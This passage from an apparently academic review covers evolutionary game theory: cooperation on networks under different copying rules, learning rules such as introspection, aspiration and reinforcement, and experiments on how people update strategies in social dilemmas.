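Local play and local copying help cooperators only when they occur together. If players copy neighbours but play against a cross-section of the whole population, every defector earns c more than every cooperator, and copying spreads defection as before. If players play with neighbours but copy people from anywhere, copying scatters the strategies across the network, so a cooperator's neighbours are no more likely to cooperate than a defector's. When players both play with and copy their neighbours, each act of copying makes two neighbours alike, so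 cooperators form patches and receive one another's benefits.

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) calculates how strong this clustering is when selection is weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect copying. If each player has k neighbours, and a cooperator and a defector share one of them, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has, so the assortment is 1/(k − 1). With four neighbours and half the population cooperating, two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with one third of a defector's.

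A cooperator on a network competes with nearby players, who may be receiving its help. If only the meetings mattered, and not this competition, the condition ab > c would become b/c > k − 1.

### Why the copying rule decides

Under pairwise comparison, which includes the Fermi rule, the focal player compares payoffs with one neighbour. Suppose one is a cooperator and the other a defector, each has four neighbours, and b = 5 and c = 1. The cooperator's three other neighbours include on average one more cooperator than the defector's three others do, which gives the cooperator an extra 5. But the defector receives 5 from the cooperator itself, so their benefits are equal on average. The cooperator also loses 1 in each of its four games, so the defector is ahead by 4 in total, or 1 per game, exactly as in a well-mixed population.

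Under death-birth updating, the focal player replaces its strategy with that of a neighbour, chosen with probability proportional to fitness. In biology, the focal player dies and a neighbour's offspring fills the gap. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* describes a social version, in which someone who has decided to change strategy tends to copy neighbours who do well. The competitors are now a cooperator and a defector who are both neighbours of the focal player, but usually not of each other. The focal player gives the same to both, so its contribution does not change the difference between them. The cooperator keeps the advantage of its extra cooperating neighbour and leads by b − ck = 5 − 4 = 1.

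Ohtsuki and colleagues also study imitation updating, in which the focal player may keep its strategy, so its own payoff competes with those of its neighbours. Comparisons between two neighbours favour the cooperator by b − ck, and comparisons between the focal player and a neighbour favour the defector by ck. Comparisons with the focal player carry 2/k times as much weight, so the cooperator's net advantage is b − ck − 2c.

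| Copying rule | Who competes | Cooperator's lead (k = 4, b = 5, c = 1) | Selection favours cooperators if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | the focal player's neighbours | 1 | b/c > k |
| Imitation | the focal player and all its neighbours | −1 | b/c > k + 2 |
| Pairwise comparison | the focal player and one neighbour | −4 | never |

"Favours" means that a single cooperator takes over with a probability above 1/N, and a single defector with a probability below 1/N. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the condition b/c > k in a million runs per setting on cycles, lattices, random networks and scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many neighbours. With 100 or 500 players, b/c had to be somewhat above k for cooperation to be favoured, and the gap was smaller with 500. The condition fit worst on networks where players differ in their number of neighbours.

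*The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak) shows that at weak selection, pairwise comparison leads to the same equation as birth-death updating, in which a player chosen by fitness replaces a random neighbour. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) proves that selection never favours cooperation under birth-death updating, whatever the starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* extends this finding to a wider class of networks, where the condition for success is the same as in a well-mixed population of the same size.

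Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) argue in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* that the fate of cooperation should not depend on a simplification like the choice between the birth-death and death-birth rules, which differ only in the order of a birth and a death. The difference has a clearer meaning for people, who might weigh their own results before they copy, or might first drop a habit and then look around for a new one. The Fermi rule, the usual choice for modelling human copying, assumes that people weigh their own results first, so at weak selection the network does not help cooperators.

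### Other games on the same networks

Ohtsuki and Nowak show that the replicator equation still holds on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, provided that selection is weak and k is above 2. Only the payoffs change. The modeller adds a term to S, the cooperator's payoff against a defector, and subtracts it from T, the defector's payoff against a cooperator. Under death-birth updating, as *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* writes it out, the term is

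[(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]

In the donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and four neighbours, this term is 1.4. It raises S from −1 to 0.4 and lowers T from 5 to 3.6, while R stays at 4 and P at 0, so cooperating strictly dominates defecting. Under pairwise comparison, the term is (R − P + S − T)/(k − 2) = −1, which hurts cooperators by lowering S to −2 and raising T to 6.

In a snowdrift game where getting home is worth 4 and clearing the road costs 3, 40 per cent of a well-mixed population cooperate. If each player interacts only with four neighbours, the share is 78 per cent under death-birth updating but 30 per cent under pairwise comparison. Earlier simulations of the snowdrift game by Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli also showed that networks can reduce cooperation. Ohtsuki and Nowak find that under pairwise comparison the network increases cooperation only if the benefit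 is more than 1.5 times the cost, however many neighbours players have.

### Public goods on a random network

Strong selection can change the result for pairwise comparison. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (Takiguchi and Nemoto, 2026) simulates 100,000 players on a random network where everyone has four neighbours. Each player's payoff comes from one public goods game with those neighbours, so the group size is 5 and each contribution of 1 returns r/5 to every member. Half the players contribute at the start, and players copy by the Fermi rule with noise level K = 1/β.

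Let d be the number of cooperating neighbours a cooperator has, minus the number that an adjacent defector has. The cooperator's lead is then

r(d + 1)/5 − 1

With very high noise, the outcome depends on the size of the average lead. The average of d is zero, for the reason given above for pairwise comparison, so cooperators win only if r is above 5, the same threshold as in randomly formed groups. Without noise, players always copy a neighbour who earned more and never one who earned less. If r is above 2.5, one extra cooperating neighbour puts a cooperator ahead, and cooperators survive. With r = 3, for example, a cooperator leads by 0.2 with one extra cooperating neighbour and trails by 0.4 with none, but the sizes of these gaps don't affect copying.

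In the simulations without noise, cooperators and defectors coexist when r is between 2.5 and 5. Even above 5, some defectors remain. A lone defector among cooperators earns more than its neighbours, so one of them copies it. The two defectors then each earn less than the cooperators around them, and one switches back to cooperating. These groups of defectors wander through the network and merge when they meet, until only one group is left.

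The survival threshold of 2.5 therefore applies to noiseless copying with four neighbours, and it rises towards 5 as noise increases. Takiguchi and Nemoto also show that, at every noise level and for any number of neighbours k, cooperators die out if r is below (k + 1)/(k − 1), which is 1.67 for four neighbours. Below this bound, even the best-placed cooperator on the edge of a cluster earns less than every adjacent defector.

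### Ties that respond to behaviour

People can also drop partners who exploit them. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, model a donation game in which each player has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. The tie between two players, which sets how often they play, quickly adjusts to the average of their levels. Each player's level gradually moves towards those of others, and it moves more strongly towards players with whom they have stronger ties and, by the Fermi rule, towards players who earn more.

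Suppose that half the population cooperates fully and half defects, with b = 5 and c = 1. Ties have a strength of 1 between two cooperators, 0.5 between a cooperator and a defector, and 0 between two defectors. A cooperator's payoff, averaged over everyone in the population, is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.75, and a defector's is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25. Cooperators earn more because they play three times as many games. Defectors play only with cooperators and earn 5 per game, while cooperators earn about 2.3 per game. If players compared earnings per game instead of total payoffs, defectors would be ahead.

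In general, full cooperators earn more than full defectors if their share is above c/(b − c), which is 25 per cent for b = 5c and 50 per cent for b = 3c. Russell and colleagues prove that average cooperation never falls if b is at least 3c and the cooperators' starting share lies between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c). If the share is strictly between those limits, the population approaches full cooperation as selection becomes stronger. The threshold 3c also applies when everyone cooperates at the same level m. Because the strength of a tie is the average of two players' levels, a player who cooperates slightly more strengthens each tie by half the increase. Per unit of extra cooperation, the player gains (b − c)m/2 from stronger ties and bears an extra cost of cm, so the increase is worthwhile only if b is above 3c.

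Part of the effect comes from copying alone. If payoffs have no influence and half the population starts as cooperators, everyone ends up at a cooperation level of about 0.61, compared with 0.5 in a well-mixed population, because players shift most towards those they have strong ties with.

Without noise, all players converge on a single level within the starting range. Russell and colleagues then let each player's level drift slightly at random, so players could reach levels nobody was using. With b = 3c, most of the population settled around 0.8, whereas a well-mixed population with the same noise stayed close to 0. The threshold at 3c applies to all values of b and c, but Russell and colleagues derived it for one way of forming ties and one copying rule, and they suggest testing other ways of forming ties.

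### Trust on lattices and around hubs

Investing dies out in well-mixed trust games for any synergy or discounting, whether players keep their roles or take turns. In *To Be a Truster or Not to Be*, Lim and Masuda also study the version where players take turns on two networks of 1,024 players. One is a square lattice, where every player has four neighbours. The other also averages four neighbours per player, but a few players, called hubs, have very many. Each player plays in the group around itself and the group around each neighbour, adds up its payoffs, and copies a neighbour by the Fermi rule with β = 10. Lim and Masuda ran each setting 50 times for 5,000 generations, with r, the payoff from a trustworthy exchange, between 0.55 and 1.

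Players who invest and are trustworthy could now survive on both networks, even with linear payoffs. On the lattice, synergy let trust survive at lower values of r, while discounting meant it needed higher ones. But on networks with hubs, synergy made trust harder to sustain, and discounting made little difference.

To explain the effect of hubs, Lim and Masuda compare two linked hubs, one surrounded by players who invest and are trustworthy, the other by players who do neither. The untrustworthy hub also plays in the trusting hub's group. With synergy, the sums in that large group dwarf everything else the two hubs earn, and the untrustworthy hub takes its part of them without returning anything. For very large hubs, the trusting hub earns more only if r is above

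w / (2[p + (1 − p)w])

where w is the synergy factor and p the proportion of the group who act as investors. With p = 0.6, this is 0.63 for w = 1.5 and 0.71 for w = 2. Without synergy, the threshold is zero.

Hubs also offer a way to promote trust. Trust survived over a wider range of payoffs when the best-connected quarter of players started out investing and trustworthy. Starting them as trustworthy non-investors helped about as much, and a mixture of both kinds of hub worked best.

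The contrast between lattices and hubs persisted when Lim and Masuda reduced β to 0.1, the population to 256 or the starting share of trusting players to 1/64, and when they raised the average number of neighbours to 12. It also persisted with 1 per cent exploration. These checks cover the widest range in any of these network studies, but they all used the Fermi rule.

When roles are fixed, investors must play with trustees but copy other investors, so the game needs a different network. Wang and colleagues arrange the two roles like the black and white squares of a chessboard. Players play with their four direct neighbours, who have the other role, and copy their four diagonal neighbours, who have the same role. The payoffs are the same as in their well-mixed game, with a tripled stake.

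On lattices of up to 600 by 600 players, trust survived if trustworthy trustees returned a moderate fraction. With a return of 20 per cent, an investor gets back only 0.6 from a trustworthy trustee and would do better to keep the 1. With 40 per cent, an investor gets back 1.2 and the trustee keeps 1.8. Trust can then spread in two steps:

1. Trustworthy trustees next to investors earn up to 1.8, while untrustworthy trustees next to non-investors earn 0. Some of the latter copy the former, so trustworthiness advances into areas where nobody invests.
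2. Non-investors in those areas see investors nearby earning more than 1 and copy them.

Untrustworthy trustees, who earn 3 when all their neighbours invest, keep invading from behind, so all four strategies persist in a shifting balance. A trustworthy trustee who returns 60 per cent keeps only 1.2, which is too little for the first step to happen fast enough, so investing dies out.

Investing was most common at a return of about 36 per cent when the stake tripled, 20 per cent when it grew sixfold and 10.5 per cent when it grew twelvefold. Each of these returns was just large enough for the investor to make a profit. Wang and colleagues found this pattern across the payoffs they tried, but they tested only one noise level and one type of lattice. The chessboard layout works only with four neighbours and two roles.

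Kumar, Capraro and Perc had earlier found that trust cannot survive on a square lattice when players take turns and copy both halves of a strategy together. Wang and colleagues attribute their different result to separating the roles. Lim and Masuda's result complicates this explanation, because trust survived on their lattice even though players copied both halves together. However, a trustworthy trustee in their game creates value, since both sides earn r. In the other two studies a trustee only divides a sum that is already fixed, so returning more to the investor always leaves the trustee with less to attract imitators.

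## Learning without copying

A player who copies judges a strategy by what it earned someone else. People can also work out which strategy would earn the most, compare their earnings with what they had hoped for, or repeat what has worked for them before. If cooperators die out in the donation game only because players copy one another, they should survive under at least one of these other ways of learning.

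| Rule | What a player does when reconsidering | What the player has to know | Cooperators' long-run share in the donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | switches to the strategy with the highest expected payoff | the payoff table and the current shares | 0 |
| Logit response | chooses among all strategies, favouring those that pay more | the same | 1/(1 + e^(βc)) |
| Introspection | compares their payoff with what another strategy would have earned them | own payoff and that of one alternative | 1/(1 + e^(βc)) |
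| Aspiration | compares their payoff with a target and tends to switch if it falls short | own payoff and the target | between 1/(1 + e^(βc)) and 1/2 |
| Reinforcement | becomes more likely to repeat an action, in proportion to what it earned | own payoff | 0, if each lesson has a small effect |

None of these rules gives cooperators a majority, and none of the formulas includes the benefit b. The examples below use b = 3, c = 1 and expected payoffs unless stated otherwise.

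### Best response and logit response

In the best-response equation, as Golman (2010) writes it in *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, every strategy loses users at a rate equal to its share, and the best strategy gains them all. In the donation game the best strategy is always to defect, so

dx/dt = −x

Cooperators fall from 90 to 1 per cent in 4.5 time units, compared with 27 under proportional imitation. The size of c doesn't matter, because players respond only to which strategy has the higher payoff. A population of only cooperators also no longer stays that way, because the first player to reconsider will defect without having seen anyone do so.

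Logit response smooths this rule. A player chooses strategy i with a probability proportional to exp(βPᵢ), where β again measures how strongly payoffs affect choices. In the donation game the probability of choosing to cooperate is 1/(1 + e^(βc)) whatever the others do, so

dx/dt = 1/(1 + e^(βc)) − x

| β (with c = 1) | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators' share in the long run | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

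Cooperators survive only as a kind of mistake, much as they do when players who copy also explore at random.

Mistakes matter more in the trust game with fixed roles, because they keep trustees from settling on one strategy. With r = 0.6 and β = 10, the two logit equations reach a steady state with about 5 per cent of investors investing and 45 per cent of trustees trustworthy. So few people invest that being trustworthy barely lowers a trustee's average payoff, and trustees choose nearly at random. Investing is still rare because it raises an investor's average payoff only if more than 62.5 per cent of trustees are trustworthy.

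### Introspection and aspiration

Under introspection, the focal player picks another strategy at random and considers what it would have earned with that strategy if everyone else had acted the same. It then switches with the Fermi probability, based on the difference between the two payoffs. In the donation game, a cooperator would always have earned c more by defecting. Cooperators therefore switch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βc)) and defectors with probability 1/(1 + e^(βc)), which gives exactly the logit equation.

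Population size does not affect this comparison. An introspective player compares the payoffs they would get from two strategies against the same co-players, so defectors don't have the extra advantage they have in small populations where players copy each other.

An aspiring player needs even less information. If A is the target payoff, the player switches to the other strategy with probability

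1/(1 + exp(β(own payoff − A)))

At rest, as many players leave cooperation as take it up, which means that

x/(1 − x) = [1 + e^(β(P₁ − A))] / [1 + e^(β(P₂ − A))]

where P₁ is the cooperators' expected payoff and P₂ the defectors'. Since P₂ is larger, the right-hand side is below 1 and cooperators stay in the minority. How small the minority is depends heavily on the target. With β = 10, the long-run shares are these:

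| Target payoff A | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators' share | 0.01% | 8% | 33% | 50% |

With a target of 1, defectors are satisfied as long as at least a third of the population cooperates, because they then earn at least 3 × 1/3 = 1. If cooperators become rarer, defectors earn less than the target and some of them try cooperating. Cooperating earns them even less, but they never compare the two payoffs. With a target of 2, almost everyone is dissatisfied and keeps switching between cooperating and defecting.

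In *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021) show that when selection is weak, cooperators outnumber defectors if R + S is greater than T + P. In the donation game R + S is b − 2c and T + P is b, so the condition is never met. The condition is the same on every network, including weighted ones, and however aspirations vary from person to person. For players who copy, by contrast, the effect of a network depends on the copying rule. When selection is weak, aspiring players change strategy almost independently of their neighbours, so they form no clusters of cooperators.

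Zhou and colleagues find that cooperation can do better in a prisoner's dilemma if players have a higher target payoff when they defect than when they cooperate. In the donation game, cooperators are the majority under the equation above when the defectors' target exceeds the cooperators' target by more than c. Such players are harder to satisfy when they defect, perhaps because of a bad conscience, so the targets already include a preference for cooperating.

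### Reinforcement leads back to the replicator equation

*Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) uses a learning theory that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in psychology in the 1950s. In its simplest version, called Cross learning, a player chooses each action with some probability. If the player takes action i and earns a payoff u, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the probability pᵢ of that action rises by θu(1 − pᵢ), and every other probability shrinks by the fraction θu. The step size θ sets how much a single result changes the probabilities.

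Let Uᵢ be the expected payoff of action i and Ū the player's average payoff over all actions. The player takes action i with probability pᵢ, which raises pᵢ by θUᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on average. The player takes another action j with probability pⱼ, which lowers pᵢ by θUⱼpᵢ on average. The expected change per round is therefore

θpᵢUᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − θpᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼUⱼ = θpᵢ(Uᵢ − Ū)

This is the replicator equation, with the probabilities of one person's actions in place of population shares. Börgers and Sarin prove that the learning process approaches the equation in the continuous-time limit, where there are many rounds and each has a small effect. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, if both players cooperate half the time, each player's probability of cooperating falls by 0.083θ per round. Proportional imitation gave the same figure, 0.083, for a population in which half the players cooperate.

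The players in this model see only their own payoffs, so behaviour that follows the replicator equation does not show that anyone is copying.

Reinforcement matches copying less exactly in a whole population, because the change in the average level of cooperation depends on how the players differ. Each player's probability p of cooperating falls in proportion to p(1 − p), which is zero for a player who always cooperates or always defects. If half the players are certain to cooperate and the other half are certain to defect, reinforcement changes nothing, whereas copying would spread defection. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, derive the equation for populations whose players have different probabilities, and the replicator equation is a special case of it.

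Learning also departs from the replicator dynamics when steps are large. All rescaled payoffs are zero or more, so even a poor result never makes the chosen action less likely. Suppose that θ = 1 and that two players with b = 2 and c = 1 meet repeatedly, each starting with a probability of 0.5 of cooperating. Mutual cooperation has a rescaled payoff of 2/3, so each cooperates with probability 0.83 after one such round and 0.94 after two. The chance that both cooperate in every round, forever, is about 15 per cent. Ianni (2011) points out that players who learn this way need not end up playing a Nash equilibrium, even when deviating from it always gives a lower payoff. Smaller steps make such outcomes rarer.

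Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Mutation-bias learning* that Cross learners quickly drift off the path of the replicator equation in games where it produces endless cycles, such as rock-paper-scissors. Adding a small pull towards a fixed mixture of actions gives the replicator equation with exploration, and the players then settle near the equilibrium. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, show that biological selection, proportional imitation and learning in which players keep a running score for each action all lead to the replicator equation in continuous time. In discrete steps the three can behave very differently, even in games with two strategies.

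### Reinforcement with memory and foresight

Cooperation does much better in some of the models that Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) cover in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*. Most of these use Q-learning. A player keeps a score Q for each action in each situation (what happened in the last round, for example), usually takes the action with the highest score, and occasionally picks one at random. After each round, the score of the chosen action becomes

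(1 − α) × old score + α × (payoff + γ × best score in the new situation)

A small α means that past experience counts for a lot, and a large γ means that the future does.

In one study in the review, two players meet repeatedly, with payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2. They cooperate at a high rate if the learning rate α is small and the discount factor γ is large, and at a lower rate if α is small but they are short-sighted. If past experience has little weight, defection prevails. Cooperative pairs learn to repeat a choice that went well and change one that went badly. If one player in such a pair defects once, that player gains an extra 0.2 in that round, but in the next round both defect and earn 0 instead of 1. Defecting is therefore worthwhile only if the next round counts for less than a fifth as much as the current one.

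Cooperation survives here because players meet the same partner repeatedly. In the donation game with random strangers, a player's defection doesn't affect how the next co-player behaves, so defecting gains c and loses nothing later. Zheng and colleagues contrast far-sighted reinforcement with short-sighted copying, but most of the models they describe also change who meets whom and what players remember. These changes could also help players who copy.

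### When dominated strategies survive

Copying players always abandon a strictly dominated strategy under the standard rules. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, prove that this is exceptional. Their theorem covers every rule that meets four conditions:

- Continuity: a small change in payoffs or shares has only a small effect on how the shares move.
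- Positive correlation: unless the population is at rest, multiplying each strategy's payoff by the rate at which its share changes, and adding up the results, gives a positive number.
- Nash stationarity: the population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium.
- Innovation: if the best strategy is one that nobody uses, and the population is not at a Nash equilibrium, some players take it up.

For every such rule, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy keeps a positive share of the population forever from most starting points. The replicator equation fails the last two conditions because nobody can copy an unused strategy. Best response fails the first because players switch abruptly when the ranking of two payoffs changes.

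Hofbauer and Sandholm's simplest example starts with rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −2. Because losses outweigh wins, the strategies' shares cycle without settling. They then add a fourth strategy, a "feeble twin" of scissors, whose payoff is always d lower than that of scissors, so it is strictly dominated.

Under the Smith rule, players consider strategies from the full list, instead of observing other players, and switch to a better one at a rate equal to the gain in payoff. With 20 per cent rock, 60 per cent paper, 19 per cent scissors, 1 per cent twin and d = 0.1, the payoffs are −1, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Many players leave rock and paper for scissors, but many also switch to the twin, which has a higher payoff than their old strategy. The twin's share grows at a rate of 0.40 and that of scissors at 0.48, even though only 1 per cent of players use the twin.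 Under the replicator equation, the twin's growth would be proportional to that small share. Mertikopoulos and Viossat identify this advantage for rare strategies as the reason that dominated ones can survive. By the time the twin begins to lose users to scissors, the cycle has returned to a stage where many players are switching away from paper.

The twin can survive even when its handicap, d, is not tiny. Under the Smith rule, it repeatedly reaches at least 10 per cent of the population for d up to 0.31, and at least 1 per cent for d up to 0.66. A feeble twin can also survive when players still copy, as Hofbauer and Sandholm showed in a variant where the payoff for losing is −1.1, giving the replicator equation a weight of nine tenths and the Smith rule one tenth.

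None of this helps cooperators in the donation game, or in any other prisoner's dilemma with two strategies. Positive correlation requires dx/dt × (P₁ − P₂) to be positive whenever the population is moving. Cooperators always earn less than defectors, so P₁ − P₂ is negative and x can only fall. Nash stationarity allows the population to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, and the only one is x = 0, so x falls toward zero. A dominated strategy can survive only if the population keeps moving, and here it can't cycle because x never rises.

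With more strategies, the twin can be a cooperator whose handicap d is the payoff it gives up to benefit its co-player, whatever strategy the co-player uses. Everybody receives the benefit equally often, so the differences between payoffs stay the same, and under the Smith rule the population moves exactly as before. Players who give up 0.31 to help others would then keep returning to 10 per cent of the population. However, their survival depends on the endless cycle of the other three strategies, and nobody starts helping because of the benefit it provides.

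In the donation game, a mixture of rules that each reduce cooperation also reduces it, because their rates add up. In other games, a mixture can lead to an outcome that neither rule usually produces alone. In one of Golman's games with five strategies, almost every population ends up with everyone using strategy 2 if it imitates the best strategy, strategy 3 if it follows the replicator equation, and strategy 4 if it follows a mixture of the two rules in any proportion.

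### The cooperation ceiling

*The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) divides learning rules by whose payoffs they use. Under extrinsic rules, such as the Moran process and the Fermi rule, players respond to what others earn in the current state. Under intrinsic rules, such as introspection and aspiration, they respond only to their own payoffs, actual or hypothetical.

Under extrinsic rules with unbiased exploration, the long-run average share of cooperators cannot exceed one half if every defector always earns more than every cooperator. The proof compares the real population with an imaginary one in which everyone earns the same as the worst-paid defector. This change raises the cooperators' payoffs and lowers or preserves the defectors', so it cannot lower the cooperators' average share. When all payoffs are equal, the two strategies differ only in name, so each has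 an average share of one half. The cooperators' average share in the real population therefore cannot be higher than that.

The result matters most in a public goods game where the whole population forms one group, because copying then reduces cooperation even if every player would gain by contributing. With eight players and r = 10, a player gets back 1.25 from their own contribution of 1. Introspective players notice the gain of 0.25 and, with β = 2, contribute 62 per cent of the time.

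Foster and colleagues calculated the long-run shares for groups of two to eight players, using 280,000 combinations of parameters for aspiration and 28,000 for each of the other rules. Cooperators were never a majority under the Moran process or the Fermi rule. Under introspection and aspiration, they were a majority in 90 per cent of cases with r above the group size and in none with r below it. In the other 10 per cent of introspection cases with r above the group size, β was 0, so payoffs had no effect.

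The intrinsic rules thus get cooperators past one half only in games where contributing is already in the player's own interest, which excludes the donation game and public goods games with r below the group size.

### Scoring strategies by log-evidence

The replicator equation can also describe a person weighing hypotheses, with shares standing for degrees of belief. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use it to model a player who plans a move by simulating both sides of a game. A strategy's score is usually its average payoff, with each possible payoff weighted by the probability of the opposing action. They keep the equation but change the score, multiplying each payoff by the logarithm of that probability instead.

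In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and with 1 added to every payoff, cooperating pays 2 or 0 and defecting pays 3 or 1. If the opponent cooperates with probability 0.5, the logarithm of both probabilities is −0.69. Cooperating scores (2 + 0) × −0.69 = −1.4 and defecting (3 + 1) × −0.69 = −2.8, so cooperating wins. In general its lead is

−c [ln y + ln(1 − y)]

where y is the probability that the opponent cooperates. This is never less than 1.39c. Both players' beliefs therefore move to full cooperation from any mixed start.

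The reversal comes entirely from how the method scores strategies. It treats each payoff as the number of times that a strategy predicts the opposing action, and calculates how likely those predictions are. A higher payoff means more predicted events, which are jointly less likely. Any strictly dominant strategy therefore loses, including cooperation in games where cooperation dominates, and there the beliefs move to mutual defection. The result is not evidence in favour of cooperation itself, and where defection dominates, a player who acts on these scores earns less than one who defects against the same opponent.

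The result also depends on how Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define the score, which leaves out a factor for the number of orders in which the predicted events could occur. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 for R, S, T and P, cooperation still wins if the factor is restored. But if every payoff is first raised by 20, which makes no difference to the usual replicator equation, restoring the factor puts defection ahead in some states and creates new rest points.

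## How people change their choices in experiments

To test whether people copy better-paid players, researchers have groups play a social dilemma for money over many rounds. They show each player some of what the others did and earned, and record who switches. The main difficulty is that in a prisoner's dilemma, the best-paid player someone can see is nearly always a defector, so anyone who starts to defect more for another reason also seems to be copying better-paid players.

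### Why defection looks like copying

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues recruited 400 first-semester biology students for *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) and divided them into groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 by 4 lattice with opposite edges joined, so every player had four neighbours. In each round, players chose one action, cooperate or defect, for all four games, then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. Two cooperators earned 0.30 euros each, and two defectors earned 0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. This is a donation game with b = 0.30 and c = 0.10, with 0.10 added to every payoff.

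A cooperator here earns 0.30 for each cooperating neighbour, and a defector earns the same plus 0.40. A cooperator therefore earns more than a defector only if it has at least two more cooperating neighbours, which is rare. As a result, players' choices can often match the action of their best-paid neighbour even if nobody copies anybody. For example, if players defect at random 70 per cent of the time and the best-paid neighbour is a defector in 95 per cent of neighbourhoods, then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68 per cent of choices match.

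Traulsen and colleagues found that 62 per cent of choices initially fitted the rule "imitate the best", and that the share of choices that did not fit fell by about 4 per cent with each round. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. They found that about 75 per cent of choices matched the best-paid neighbour's last action, but this figure was almost identical to the level of defection, and the two rose together.

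To find out how much of the match is accidental, they used a randomisation test:

1. Keep every player's sequence of choices as it was.
2. Give each player randomly chosen neighbours in place of the real ones.
3. Count how often the choices match the best-paid of these false neighbours, whom the player cannot have been copying.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and compare the real figure with the resulting range.

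The real figure was slightly above the range that chance produced, a statistically significant difference. In an earlier experiment in Madrid, described in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), 169 students played on a single 13 by 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Over 70 per cent of choices matched the best-paid neighbour's, but here a thousand reshuffles produced similar figures. When asked afterwards how they had decided, none of the students said they had imitated their best-paid neighbour.

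The two experiments differ in the number of neighbours, the payoffs and the size of the lattice, any of which may explain why their results disagree. Both results are hard to reconcile with a population that always copies the neighbour with the highest payoff, but they provide less evidence about weaker forms of copying, such as the Fermi rule.

### Payoff differences, exploration and fixed neighbours

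Traulsen and colleagues also compared each player with the best-paid neighbour who had used the other strategy. The probability of switching rose with that neighbour's lead in earnings, and the Fermi rule fitted best with a selection intensity of β = 1.20 per euro. At that value, the rule gives a player a 62 per cent chance of switching when the neighbour is 0.40 euros ahead and a 77 per cent chance at 1 euro ahead.

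A single curve hides a problem, because cooperators and defectors face opposite comparisons. With these payoffs, a cooperator is never more than 0.20 euros ahead of a defecting neighbour, and a defector is never more than 0.20 behind a cooperating one. If cooperators simply switched more often than defectors, a curve through all the data would rise even if nobody cared about the size of the difference. Traulsen and colleagues therefore fitted the two groups separately as well, which gives these probabilities of switching:

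| Best-paid neighbour with the other strategy | 1.00 behind | 0.40 behind | 0.40 ahead | 1.00 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator switches to defection | cannot arise | cannot arise | 59% | 69% |
| Defector switches to cooperation | 14% | 23% | cannot arise | cannot arise |

Both groups respond to the payoff difference, although the estimate for cooperators is less certain (β = 0.67 with an error of 0.28, against 0.99 with an error of 0.23 for defectors). According to the fitted curves, 53 per cent of cooperators and 31 per cent of defectors would switch if the neighbour earned exactly the same. The usual Fermi rule gives 50 per cent for both.

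Players also switched when they had nobody to copy. Defectors whose four neighbours all defected changed to cooperation in 25 per cent of 1,400 cases. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators changed to defection 28 per cent of the time, but there were only 45 such cases, so the two rates may well be equal. Models often set the rate of this kind of switching, called exploration, at 1 per cent or less. In the 2012 analysis, Grujić and colleagues found that exploration declined over the rounds but remained substantial.

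This much exploration may explain why fixed neighbours made no difference to cooperation. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while in the other ten the computer moved every player to a new position after each round. Cooperation began at 70.0 per cent with fixed neighbours and 70.6 per cent with changing ones, and fell at about the same rate in both. In simulations with the fitted rules, the lattice helped cooperators only when players imitated the best neighbour and never explored. With exploration, clusters of cooperators broke up as fast as they formed.

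The control only approximated a large population of strangers, because each group had just 16 players. Any two players had a 4 in 15 chance of meeting in each round, so they met six or seven times on average over the game. But the Madrid experiment compared the two arrangements with 169 players, and cooperation settled at around 20 per cent in both.

### Hiding what the neighbours earned

A player with few cooperating neighbours earns little and is likely to be next to better-paid defectors. If such a player stops cooperating, they may be responding to their neighbours' earnings or may be disappointed by their neighbours' choices. Experimenters can tell these explanations apart by hiding neighbours' earnings from some players.

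Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, did this with 144 people in Brussels, in nine groups of 16 on the same kind of lattice. Five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings after each of the 50 rounds, and four groups saw only the choices. Two cooperators earned 5 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 6 and the cooperator 0. The experimenters labelled the choices blue and yellow instead of "cooperate" and "defect".

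Their regression predicts how likely a player is to switch, given how many points ahead the neighbours are:

| Neighbours' lead in points | −10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings hidden | 24% | 29% | 35% | 41% |
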